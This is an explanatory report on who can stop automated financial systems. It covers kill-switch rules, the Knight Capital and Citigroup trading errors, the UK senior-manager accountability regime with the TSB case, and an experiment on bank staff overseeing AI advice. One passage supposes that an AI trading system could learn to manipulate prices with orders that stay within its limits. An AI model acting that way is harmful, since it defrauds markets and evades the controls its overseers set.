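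Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply and that the firm has reviewed them. The US rule therefore puts the chief executive's name on record, whereas Article 2 concerns whoever can act at that moment. The chief executive is unlikely to be the person who stops a loop during trading, but having to certify the controls gives her a reason to find out whether anyone could. However, the rule is meant to keep bad orders out of the market, and it has no equivalent of Article 12 for orders already in it.

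### What supervisors found

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU. They were responding to a 2022 flash crash, a sudden fall and recovery in prices, that a mistaken Citigroup order had caused in Nordic markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but that implementation and governance were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA did not say how many firms fell short, so the significance of the finding is hard to judge.

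The briefing that followed on 26 February 2026 is not binding, but its detail suggests where the weaknesses were. Much of it concerns who can override a limit. ESMA distinguishes a hard block, which stops an order, from a soft block, which warns the trader and lets her continue. RTS 6 requires hard blocks, and ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trading desk can override it. A trader should not be able to lift a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, unless the firm has first reviewed the limit thoroughly with its risk and compliance staff. She also should not be able to get around it by splitting the order.

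ESMA also expects the team that monitors trading to be independent of the traders and able to challenge them. The head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders. An IT department may be independent, but ESMA does not think it has the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. Bank supervisors likewise expect people who review models to have both independence and standing.

A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA accepts that the firm may lack direct control over the supplier's system and may have to rely on contractual promises for some technical requirements. But it says the contract should give the firm an "unconditional capacity" to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help. This is sensible, because a promise that the algorithm complies with the law doesn't help the firm stop it when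 it is stuck in a loop.

Neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it mentions AI, so ESMA applies the existing rules. It notes that some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often with no human intervention. Firms should consider the full range of signals the AI might produce when they set their limits. A value limit works fairly well here because it blocks an oversized order whether a simple formula or a neural network produced it. It is less useful if an AI system learns to manipulate prices with orders that all stay within the limits. Firms use separate surveillance software to look for manipulation, and RTS 6 allows that software until the following trading day to produce an alert.

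RTS 6 requires firms to test an algorithm again after a material change. A firm that adjusts its AI by retraining it slightly every week may never make a change that seems large enough to require new tests, even if the system behaves quite differently after a year. ESMA warns firms to manage this risk and suggests that they consider retesting after retraining a machine-learning component or changing the logic of a kill switch. The EU's AI Act adds little here because it does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use.

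A firm cannot avoid these rules by having a trader approve each order, because ESMA still considers it algorithmic trading if a computer chose the price, timing or quantity. Human approval can therefore add to the automatic limits but not replace them.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms behave in markets, reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, and at many of them an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm's internal systems. The problems were mostly with people. Some firms had not clearly defined who owned the controls, and some lists of algorithms did not show who could operate them. Some compliance staff had only a weak understanding of how the controls worked.

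That last finding limits what Article 2 can achieve, because a compliance officer who can reach the holder of the switch at any time still has to know when to call. The FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, or formal confirmations that they would make the necessary improvements (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The sample of ten firms is small, and the FCA does not report in the review how quickly they could cancel their orders.

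In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, has found problems with the limits themselves. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds for their business or left some types of order out of the checks. Others had no adequate procedure for raising a limit during the day and restoring it afterward. Some let an exchange set their financial limits unilaterally, although the SEC requires firms to keep exclusive control of them. Others had not documented their annual review, so their chief executives had little basis for certifying it. FINRA does not say how common these failings were.

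### What cancelling orders leaves undone

Suppose the bank's automatic limits fail and a trader stops the loop after 50 seconds, when the algorithm has sent $50 million of orders. If 80% of them have already traded, the kill functionality cancels only the remaining $10 million. The bank is left with $40 million of shares for a client who wanted $5 million.

The bank now has to sell the remaining $35 million. Its buying probably pushed up the price, which will tend to fall again once the buying stops. If the bank sells at an average of 2% below what it paid, it loses $700,000. Selling faster would push the price down further, while selling slowly would leave the bank exposed to other market moves. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 came from unwanted positions like this one.

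An exchange can sometimes cancel completed trades. In January 2010, US exchanges cancelled trades in the technology company Rambus after erroneous orders drove its share price down by about 35%. But exchanges mainly do this for trades at plainly wrong prices. The bank in the earlier example paid roughly the market price, and the sellers may already have spent the money, so its trades would normally stand.

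Cancelling every order can also harm a part of the bank where nothing has gone wrong. Suppose another desk has bought $30 million of shares from a client. To hedge against a fall in the market, it is using an algorithm to sell stock index futures, which gain value for the seller when the index falls. The algorithm has sold $12 million of them when the trader, trying to stop the loop, cancels all the bank's orders on every exchange. The other $18 million of shares is now unhedged. If the market drops 3% before the desk notices, the desk loses $540,000 on those shares.

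Article 12 requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its orders and to trace each one to its source. A trader who knows which algorithm is looping can therefore cancel its orders and leave the hedges in place. In the first minute she may not know, and the algorithm sends another $1 million of orders every second she spends finding out. The firm can at least decide in advance, in its policy, whether she should cancel everything when she is unsure.

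Some firms also must keep trading to meet their obligations. A market maker, for instance, agrees with an exchange to keep offering prices at which it will buy and sell. If it cancels all its orders, it may breach that agreement and leave other investors with nobody to trade with. The PRA therefore expects risk managers to plan for algorithms that stop unexpectedly as well as ones that run out of control.

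Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and must have another way to manage its outstanding orders and positions. It must also be able to calculate its exposure in real time, so the trader knows how many unwanted shares the firm owns. The PRA adds that the firm should specify what using the kill switch does to orders already placed.

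For the bank in the example, this fallback might be a trader with a separate connection to the exchange and a list of hedges to restore first. The trader also needs permission to sell $35 million of shares at a loss. The person who can operate the kill functionality may not have that permission, so the bank has to decide in advance who will have it.

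## Two trading failures in which the stop came late

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems traded out of control for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Ten years later, a Citigroup trader in London who wanted to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time it stopped the order 14 minutes later.

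### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

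In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

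The first warnings came at about 8:01 on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of staff. The emails named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders, which Knight had received before the market opened at 9:30 and intended for the opening auction. It kept sending new orders to the market for each one, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them and had sold short (sold without owning) $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

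Senior staff saw the positions building from the start, in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could block orders, and at the morning's average pace Knight was taking on that much in less than a second. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

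The exchange noticed too, and its chief executive said it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening, according to Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in the New York Times. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Their guess was understandable because the code was new that day, but removing it made Power Peg start on those servers as well.

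It is not entirely clear who ended the trading. The SEC wrote that Knight stopped sending orders. But the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), reported that the exchange called Knight at about 9:35 and several more times "before deciding to shut the firm off". If the Journal's sources were right, the exchange decided to stop the trading, not Knight's own staff.

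Knight then had to get rid of the shares. The exchange canceled some trades in only six of the 148 stocks in which it had found irregular trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the positions at a discount, and Knight needed emergency financing to stay open. Knight first put its loss at $440 million. The final cost was $461.1 million, including $457.6 million of trading losses, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*.

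In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5.

### What an earlier stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute. If Knight lost money at a constant rate, an earlier stop would have had these effects:

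| Trading stops after | Loss by then | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |

The five-minute row roughly matches the time of the exchange's first call, according to the Journal. Disconnecting the router during that call would have cut the loss to about a ninth of its final size.

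The constant rate of loss is an assumption, and it probably understates how much an early stop would have saved. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported an analysis showing that the exchange's total trading volume was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Volume peaked at 9:58, at six times the average. If the losses followed the volume, Knight lost less in the early minutes than the table assumes. A small unwanted position is also easier to sell without moving the price.

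### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The FCA's *Final Notice* and the PRA's *Final Notice*, both dated 17 May 2024, describe a trading error at Citigroup's London broker. A client asked to sell stock index futures, and a trader wanted to hedge part of the resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

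The trader did check the value, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, and the system substituted a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected amount. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with hard and soft blocks mixed together and 18 visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them. One soft block had a $100 million limit on the basket's total value, but because of the missing data, its message showed only that the total could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that displayed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

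The hard blocks had removed 58 orders worth $248 billion, because each exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trading system rejected another seven orders, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. No hard block applied to the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013. By the time of the error it was set at $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the whole basket if it had applied to this trade.

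That left 284 orders worth $189 billion. At 08:56:40 an algorithm began selling them in small slices, on a schedule meant to last the rest of the day. As it sold, automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, worth $163 billion, but not the other 42. The slow schedule was lucky, since an algorithm that sold quickly could have done far more damage before anyone reacted.

The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave and had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually watched orders from outside clients. Within six seconds of the start, that desk's screen received 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million, but nobody there escalated them. Markets were falling and clients were asking why, so the desk called other traders and searched the news for a cause. It learned that Citigroup was the cause only after the trader had cancelled the order.

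A separate risk team also had the job of spotting disorderly trading. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error at 09:07 while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade properly. The risk screen showed a large and fast-growing short position. The trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, "after several attempts". Neither regulator explains why it took several. At the average pace of about $100 million a minute, Citigroup sold some $350 million of shares between the discovery and the cancellation.

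An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. In Germany, BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) announced a fine of €12.975 million on an affiliate that lacked effective trading limits. Markets Media (2024) reported that the affiliate had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible for it.

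The PRA's fine covered four years of weak controls as well as that morning. In 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors warned that the firm might be unable to monitor the activation of its kill switch effectively. In 2020 they found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, including in the order system used in 2022. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff identified in those years, but in some areas its fixes were incomplete or too slow.

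### Where each stop broke down

The table compares both cases with the six parts of intervention authority.

| Part | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Named holder | The SEC identified nobody with the job of stopping the router; technicians led the response | The usual monitoring team was on leave, and its cover did not act |
| Defined power | No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | The trader could cancel the order, but could also override the soft blocks |
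| Trigger | A $2 million limit with no alarm or block attached | 284 alerts that nobody escalated |
| Technical means | No automatic halt in the router | Cancellation worked after several attempts; no hard block on the basket's total |
| Fallback | No incident procedure; a discounted sale and emergency financing | Senior trading and risk staff became involved promptly afterwards |
| Evidence | Reviews never considered a malfunction in the router | Tests covered each system separately, never an order's whole path |

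Both firms received warnings, but detection still failed. Knight's warnings went to people with no reason to read them, and Citigroup's came in a list so long that it was easier to dismiss than to read. Knight's staff did see that something was wrong within minutes of the market opening, so poor detection explains little of the 45 minutes there. At Citigroup, it explains more than ten of the 14 minutes.

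There is less evidence about authority. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, but it did not report that anyone was refused permission. Still, the router carried about 1% of all US share trading, and a technician who is unsure whether he may cut off that many customers has good reason to try a repair first. Authority hardly mattered at Citigroup. The trader had the power to cancel and used it as soon as the error was clear, while the people monitoring the market did not know that Citigroup had anything to cancel.

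Knight's lack of an automatic halt is harder to excuse because one of its trading groups already had one, which stopped certain strategies when they exceeded their loss limits. Citigroup also had the control it needed, but only in New York. It added a $4 billion limit in London eleven days after the error, so cost and difficulty presumably don't explain the nine-year delay.

Knight's technicians made their costliest mistake when they tried to find the cause of the fault before stopping the router. They needed the cause only to repair it, and knowing that the router was sending orders nobody wanted was enough to justify a stop. They then misdiagnosed the fault and spread it from one server to eight. Citigroup's covering desk made a different error by looking for the cause outside the firm. A rule that tells staff to disconnect first, whenever positions pass a set limit, would avoid both problems.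 False alarms would sometimes interrupt customers, but a few minutes' interruption would surely cost a firm like Knight less than $10 million a minute.

### Stops that worked

Knight and Citigroup are well documented because they failed, and the regulators wrote their accounts to justify penalties. The two cases are good evidence of how a stop can fail and how much a firm can lose in a few minutes. But they cannot establish how often stops fail, whether firms with all six parts do better, or whether a missing part usually leads to a loss. Citigroup's London desk traded for nine years without the limit that New York had, and other firms may have similar gaps that never lead to a loss.

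A fair test would also count cases where someone stopped a faulty system in time, but very little has been published about them. Some of the best evidence comes from the Citigroup case, where automatic controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the $444 billion basket by value.

The PRA also describes a manual stop at Citigroup in May 2021. A router was sending about 600 orders a second for one company's shares, and the exchange noticed at 14:27. A technical support team obtained approval from the trading desk responsible and by 14:45 had cancelled the original order, which ended all the others. Those 18 minutes are a long time for a trading system, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the end of them. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the router had probably been sending orders for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's own monitors raised no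 alarm because a software bug had disabled the check for duplicate orders four months earlier.

Outside trading, banks sometimes catch very large errors before they lose any money. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (The Irish Times, 2025). Two employees missed the error, but the bank reversed it. Citigroup had ten such near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before, according to an internal document seen by the Financial Times and reported by Fortune (2025). The bank could recover these payments, which made the errors easier to undo than mistaken share trades.

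Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so the public record is far from complete, according to InvestmentNews' *Which Wall Street bank accidentally sent $81 TRILLION to a customer's account?*. The banks' own records could fill part of the gap. In January 2022, three months before the London error, the PRA criticised Citigroup for not addressing a request that it use its history of incidents and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first.

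## Making a named person answerable

Regulators fined Knight and Citigroup as firms, so the shareholders paid. British regulators can also penalise the executive in charge, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament created in response to the financial crisis of 2008. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), a parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". The commission argued that nobody is accountable unless a particular individual is.

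The regime has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. It centers on the accountable senior manager, whom a regulator can hold personally answerable for a defined area of the firm. That manager may not be able to stop a system in that area.

### From appointment to penalty

Suppose a British bank wants a new chief operating officer, whose area will include the system that decides personal loans. The bank must first satisfy itself that she is competent and honest. It then applies to the regulators, and she cannot take the job until they approve her. They review her record and sometimes interview her, although they interviewed only about 5% of candidates when the PRA evaluated the regime. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone, but a firm can withdraw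 an application that looks likely to fail.

The bank also writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, which lists what that person will answer for. A second document, the responsibilities map, brings together the management arrangements of the whole bank, so that a regulator can see whether any area has no one responsible for it. The regulators prescribe some responsibilities, such as the bank's approach to outsourcing, and the bank must allocate each one to a senior manager.

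Once in the job, she must take reasonable steps to ensure that her area is under effective control and complies with the rules. She may delegate the work, but she must also take reasonable steps to manage the delegation. Because these duties are to take reasonable steps, a failure in her area does not by itself put her in breach. She must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know.

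If she falls short, the regulators can fine her, censure her publicly, restrict or withdraw her approval, or ban her from the industry. The bank can withhold a deferred bonus or claw back one it has already paid. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison.

A chief operating officer is unlikely to be watching a trading screen when an algorithm goes wrong. The certification part of the regime covers people below her who could do significant harm. The firm must confirm every year that they are fit for their jobs, but the regulators do not approve them. One certified role covers staff who approve trading algorithms, or changes to them, for use, and staff with significant responsibility for monitoring whether the algorithms comply with the firm's obligations. Any power these staff have to switch an algorithm off comes from the firm's own policy, not from certification.

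### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators consulted on changes meant to halve the regime's burden on firms. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. According to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026), the first changes affect the statements and maps of responsibilities and the "12-week rule", which lets somebody cover for an absent senior manager without prior approval.

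Larger changes, set out in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), need an act of Parliament. The Treasury plans to remove certification from statute, let the regulators decide what responsibility statements contain, and allow firms to fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The legislation was still a bill in early November, when Salem and Borley's *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA* (2026) discussed its likely effects.

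Several firms told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality, and those with many certified staff had to carry out thousands of assessments a year. A small minority of respondents said that certification supports individual accountability below the senior managers. The minority has a point about automated systems, because the staff who approve and monitor an algorithm are much closer to the controls for stopping it than any senior manager. The Treasury expects the regulators to use their own rules to ensure that such staff remain suitable, so the effect depends on what those rules contain.

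Lawyers have also warned that appointment by notification could let unsuitable people become senior managers, according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The regulators would lose an early check on these appointees but could still penalise them later, because they would have the same duties as other senior managers.

### Other countries

Ireland has copied the British model most closely. Its Senior Executive Accountability Regime, in force since July 2024, combines prior approval by the central bank with responsibility statements, responsibility maps and a duty to take reasonable steps. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024. Firms register their accountable executives, and the regulators can disqualify them. Australian law also requires firms to defer part of an executive's bonus and reduce it if she breaches her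 duties.

Singapore's central bank relies on guidelines, in effect since September 2021, which ask firms to identify their senior managers and make their responsibilities clear. Breaching the guidelines is not in itself an offence. Since 2017, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required the firms it licenses to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including information technology.

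The United States has no equivalent regime. Bank regulators review senior appointments in advance mainly at troubled banks, and no general rule requires a bank to file a map of who answers for what. Regulators instead rely on powers to fine individuals and to remove them from banking. To remove someone, a regulator must show misconduct, such as a violation of law or an unsafe practice. It must also show that the misconduct harmed the bank or its depositors or benefited the person, and that the person was dishonest or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. In 2026 the OCC and FDIC raised the bar for calling a practice "unsafe or unsound", which presumably makes some removals harder too.

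US law requires some executives to personally certify specific controls, as a broker's chief executive does each year under the market access rule. Where no such rule applies, an American examiner has to ask the bank who is responsible for a loan system, whereas a British supervisor should already have the name on file.

### TSB's new platform, April 2018

The best-documented technology case under the British regime began at TSB, a retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had separated from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, intending to move it to a version of Sabadell's platform. That October, TSB hired Carlos Abarca, Sabadell's information chief, as its chief information officer. He had also run the Spanish arm of SABIS, Sabadell's IT business. TSB engaged SABIS to build and operate the new platform. SABIS relied on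 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

On paper, Abarca's responsibility was clear. The PRA's notice on his later fine records that he was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

TSB planned to switch in November 2017. When testing fell behind, TSB postponed the move, and Abarca played a key part in that decision. Meanwhile, the few services it had already moved, including the mobile app and cash machines, kept having problems. In October 2017, Abarca and other executives reported that some of these problems came from defects that testing had missed, but TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

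On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was comfortable that it was ready, although some tests were unfinished. The day before, it had asked its four most critical subcontractors to confirm that they were ready. Three had done so, and the fourth followed on 10 April. Nearly all these assurances had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. On 17 April Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers included a 972-page memorandum recommending the move, but not the letter from SABIS.

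TSB moved its customers to the new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed almost at once. Online, mobile and telephone banking broke down, and all 550 branches had problems. The failures affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. Reverting to the old platform was "essentially impossible" once the data had moved.

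In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million for operational resilience failures, and the PRA, which is part of the Bank of England, fined it £18.9 million. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England. The failures cost TSB £366 million in all, and its chief executive lost his job, according to Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures*.

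In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, about five and a half weeks' income. It started from 15% of his annual income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he settled. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest, or that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly.

The PRA held Abarca responsible for asking too little of the supplier, not for the technical faults themselves, which lay mostly in configuration, capacity and coding. He had not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the earlier problems. He had not obtained enough assurance that the preparations were complete, or that SABIS was managing its subcontractors properly. He had also relied on the letter without investigating or challenging it. Contracts that complied with the outsourcing rules were not enough. In the PRA's words, his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses for a CIO in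 his position".

The steps Abarca missed would have taken fairly little effort. SABIS completed its outstanding tests on 17 April, so he could have asked for an updated confirmation before the board met on the 18th. He could also have asked SABIS whether it had checked what its subcontractors told it, and shown the board the caveats. These steps might not have revealed the faults, but a person in his position could have taken all of them.

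### Accountability, authority and knowledge

Firms often conflate accountability, authority and knowledge. A manager is accountable if a regulator can call on her to explain afterwards, and perhaps penalise her. She has authority if she can restrict or suspend the system now. She has the knowledge to use that authority if she learns of a fault in time and understands it well enough to decide.

Abarca was plainly accountable for SABIS, but his authority was partial. TSB's board had delegated final approval to a sub-committee, which could authorise an executive team to begin the migration. Still, he had helped to postpone it once, and a franker report might have delayed it again. He knew least about the subcontractors, where the risk was greatest. After the migration weekend his authority hardly mattered, because there was no working fallback and nobody could have reversed the move.

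Citigroup's trader, by contrast, had the authority to intervene and lacked only the information needed to do so. A better-informed trader would have acted sooner, within the limits of human attention.

A firm can meet the demand for accountability but neglect the other two. Suppose the British bank's loan system develops the fault from the earlier example and starts refusing 80 sound applicants a day. The chief operating officer's statement of responsibilities lists the system, the map shows her in charge of it, and the regulators have approved her. But under the bank's policy, only a credit committee that meets monthly can suspend a lending system. Approval rates go to analysts in the lending department, who send her a quarterly summary.

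If the fault begins just after one summary, she may not hear of it for 60 working days, by which time the bank will have wrongly refused 4,800 people. The power to suspend the system would not help during those 60 days, because she would have no reason to use it. A daily report would help somewhat even without that power, because she could call an emergency meeting of the committee. Throughout this period, if a supervisor asked who was responsible for the system, the bank could answer correctly and with full documentation. The supervisor would have to ask separately what she can do to the system and when she would find out that she needed to act.

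The PRA expects firms that use algorithmic trading to settle who controls the kill switch as well as who is accountable, which avoids part of this problem. The general regime includes no similar expectation for a loan system. A bank could write the power to suspend the system into its responsibility statements, but a statement could omit that power and still be accurate.

### What the regime has changed

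The PRA surveyed firms and their senior managers for its 2020 evaluation. About 94% of the senior managers who responded, and 96% of the firms, said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the firms concerned. The larger problem is that the PRA ran the survey, because a bank has little to gain from telling its own supervisor that a flagship reform has failed. The PRA itself advised caution for that reason.

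A survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more independent. In 2016, 58% agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong, and by 2019 this had risen to 66%. The rise is encouraging, but the group of employees surveyed changed over time, and the survey included no comparison with banks outside the regime.

About 70% of PRA supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account, and supervisors increasingly wrote to firms asking for a senior manager to take charge of a particular risk. The regime's most useful contribution to intervention authority is probably that it gives supervisors a named person to press when they are worried about an automated system.

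The disciplinary record is less impressive. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaching the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, although it had approved people for some 7,850 senior roles. Between 2014 and 2018, firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events, but the PRA could not show that the regime had added anything to existing rules on pay.

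Penalties are rare. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* reports that the FCA opened 68 investigations into senior managers between 2017 and 2024, but only two people received final notices, the documents that conclude a case. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* describes a case after Abarca's that was only the third since 2016 in which either regulator had successfully acted against a senior manager for breaching the conduct rules.

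The FCA opened seven investigations into senior managers between November 2024 and July 2025, after only one in the first ten months of 2024, according to *A View From The Exchange* (Ashurst, 2025), a law firm's summary of figures it requested from the FCA. *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the FCA proposed changes in June 2026 to allow higher fines on individuals, because tribunals had forced it to reduce some penalties.

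These numbers are consistent with managers behaving well because they fear a penalty, but also with managers having learned that a penalty is unlikely. Regulators have acknowledged that the regime has worked better as a deterrent, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but successful deterrence leaves few cases to count. The FCA can also restrict a senior manager's approval without her consent, which could matter while a problem is still unfolding, but it did not do so in either of the two years covered by its *Enforcement data* (2026).

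### Blame without control

The main objection to naming individuals is that the blame may fall on someone who had no real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because, like the front of a car in a crash, the person absorbs the impact and protects the rest of the system. A bank could name a junior executive as responsible for a system she can neither understand nor stop, and blame her when it fails.

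The TSB case gives the objection some support. Abarca worked within a large structure of committees, auditors and risk staff, and outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the programme. Another senior manager shared responsibility for compliance with the outsourcing rules. The board could have asked to see the letter from SABIS but chose to rely on one paragraph. A single executive's omissions seem unlikely to explain a failure on that scale, and the PRA said only that they contributed to it.

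But the PRA also fined the bank, more than 200 times as much, and it judged Abarca on steps he could have taken, which is the best reply to the objection. A manager who lacks the power to stop a system can meet a duty to take reasonable steps by asking the board for that power, and by telling the regulators if the board refuses. The regulator has to prove that the manager did too little. Parliament originally legislated to make senior managers prove that they had done enough, but it dropped that requirement in 2016.

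A personal duty may even help to close the gap between accountability and authority. An executive who could lose her career over a loan system has good reason to read her statement of responsibilities closely and to refuse the job unless she can shut the system off and receives a daily report on it.

The reply is weaker for junior staff, because an analyst who monitors an algorithm usually can't negotiate her powers as a chief operating officer can. Some respondents also warned the Treasury that cutting too many senior roles could leave the remaining managers with too much responsibility. And regulators decide what was reasonable long afterwards, five years later in Abarca's case. He settled, as people often do to get the discount, so no tribunal examined whether the PRA had set the standard fairly.

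Personal liability can also discourage a manager from stopping a system. The regulators penalised TSB and Abarca over a disruption to banking services, and a manager who suspends a payment system also causes a disruption. If she expects blame for an unnecessary stop but hopes a suspected fault will turn out to be minor, she may well wait. A bank that wants her to act early should state in its policy that it will not punish a stop made in good faith on the evidence available at the time.

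## Whether a human overseer can act in time

A manager who gets a daily report on a system and has the authority to stop it can still use that authority badly. She might accept a wrong decision because a computer produced it, or override a right one because she distrusts the computer. She might also fail to notice a problem. The EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, mentions "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's advice uncritically. Experiments suggest that the opposite mistake is also common.

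### An experiment with bank staff

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as loan and job applicants. They lent each applicant tokens worth about €4.30, tripled the amount, and let the applicant decide how much to pay back. They also counted how many sums each applicant could do in five minutes. They used these results to train two kinds of model. The "fair" models predicted repayment or performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser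 extent, to Germans.

Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair model and 477 saw grades from a generic model. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This bias disappeared with a fair model, but became a bias against women with a generic one. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

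But the professionals did not follow any of the models closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They were influenced by some of the bias in bad advice while missing much of the benefit of good advice.

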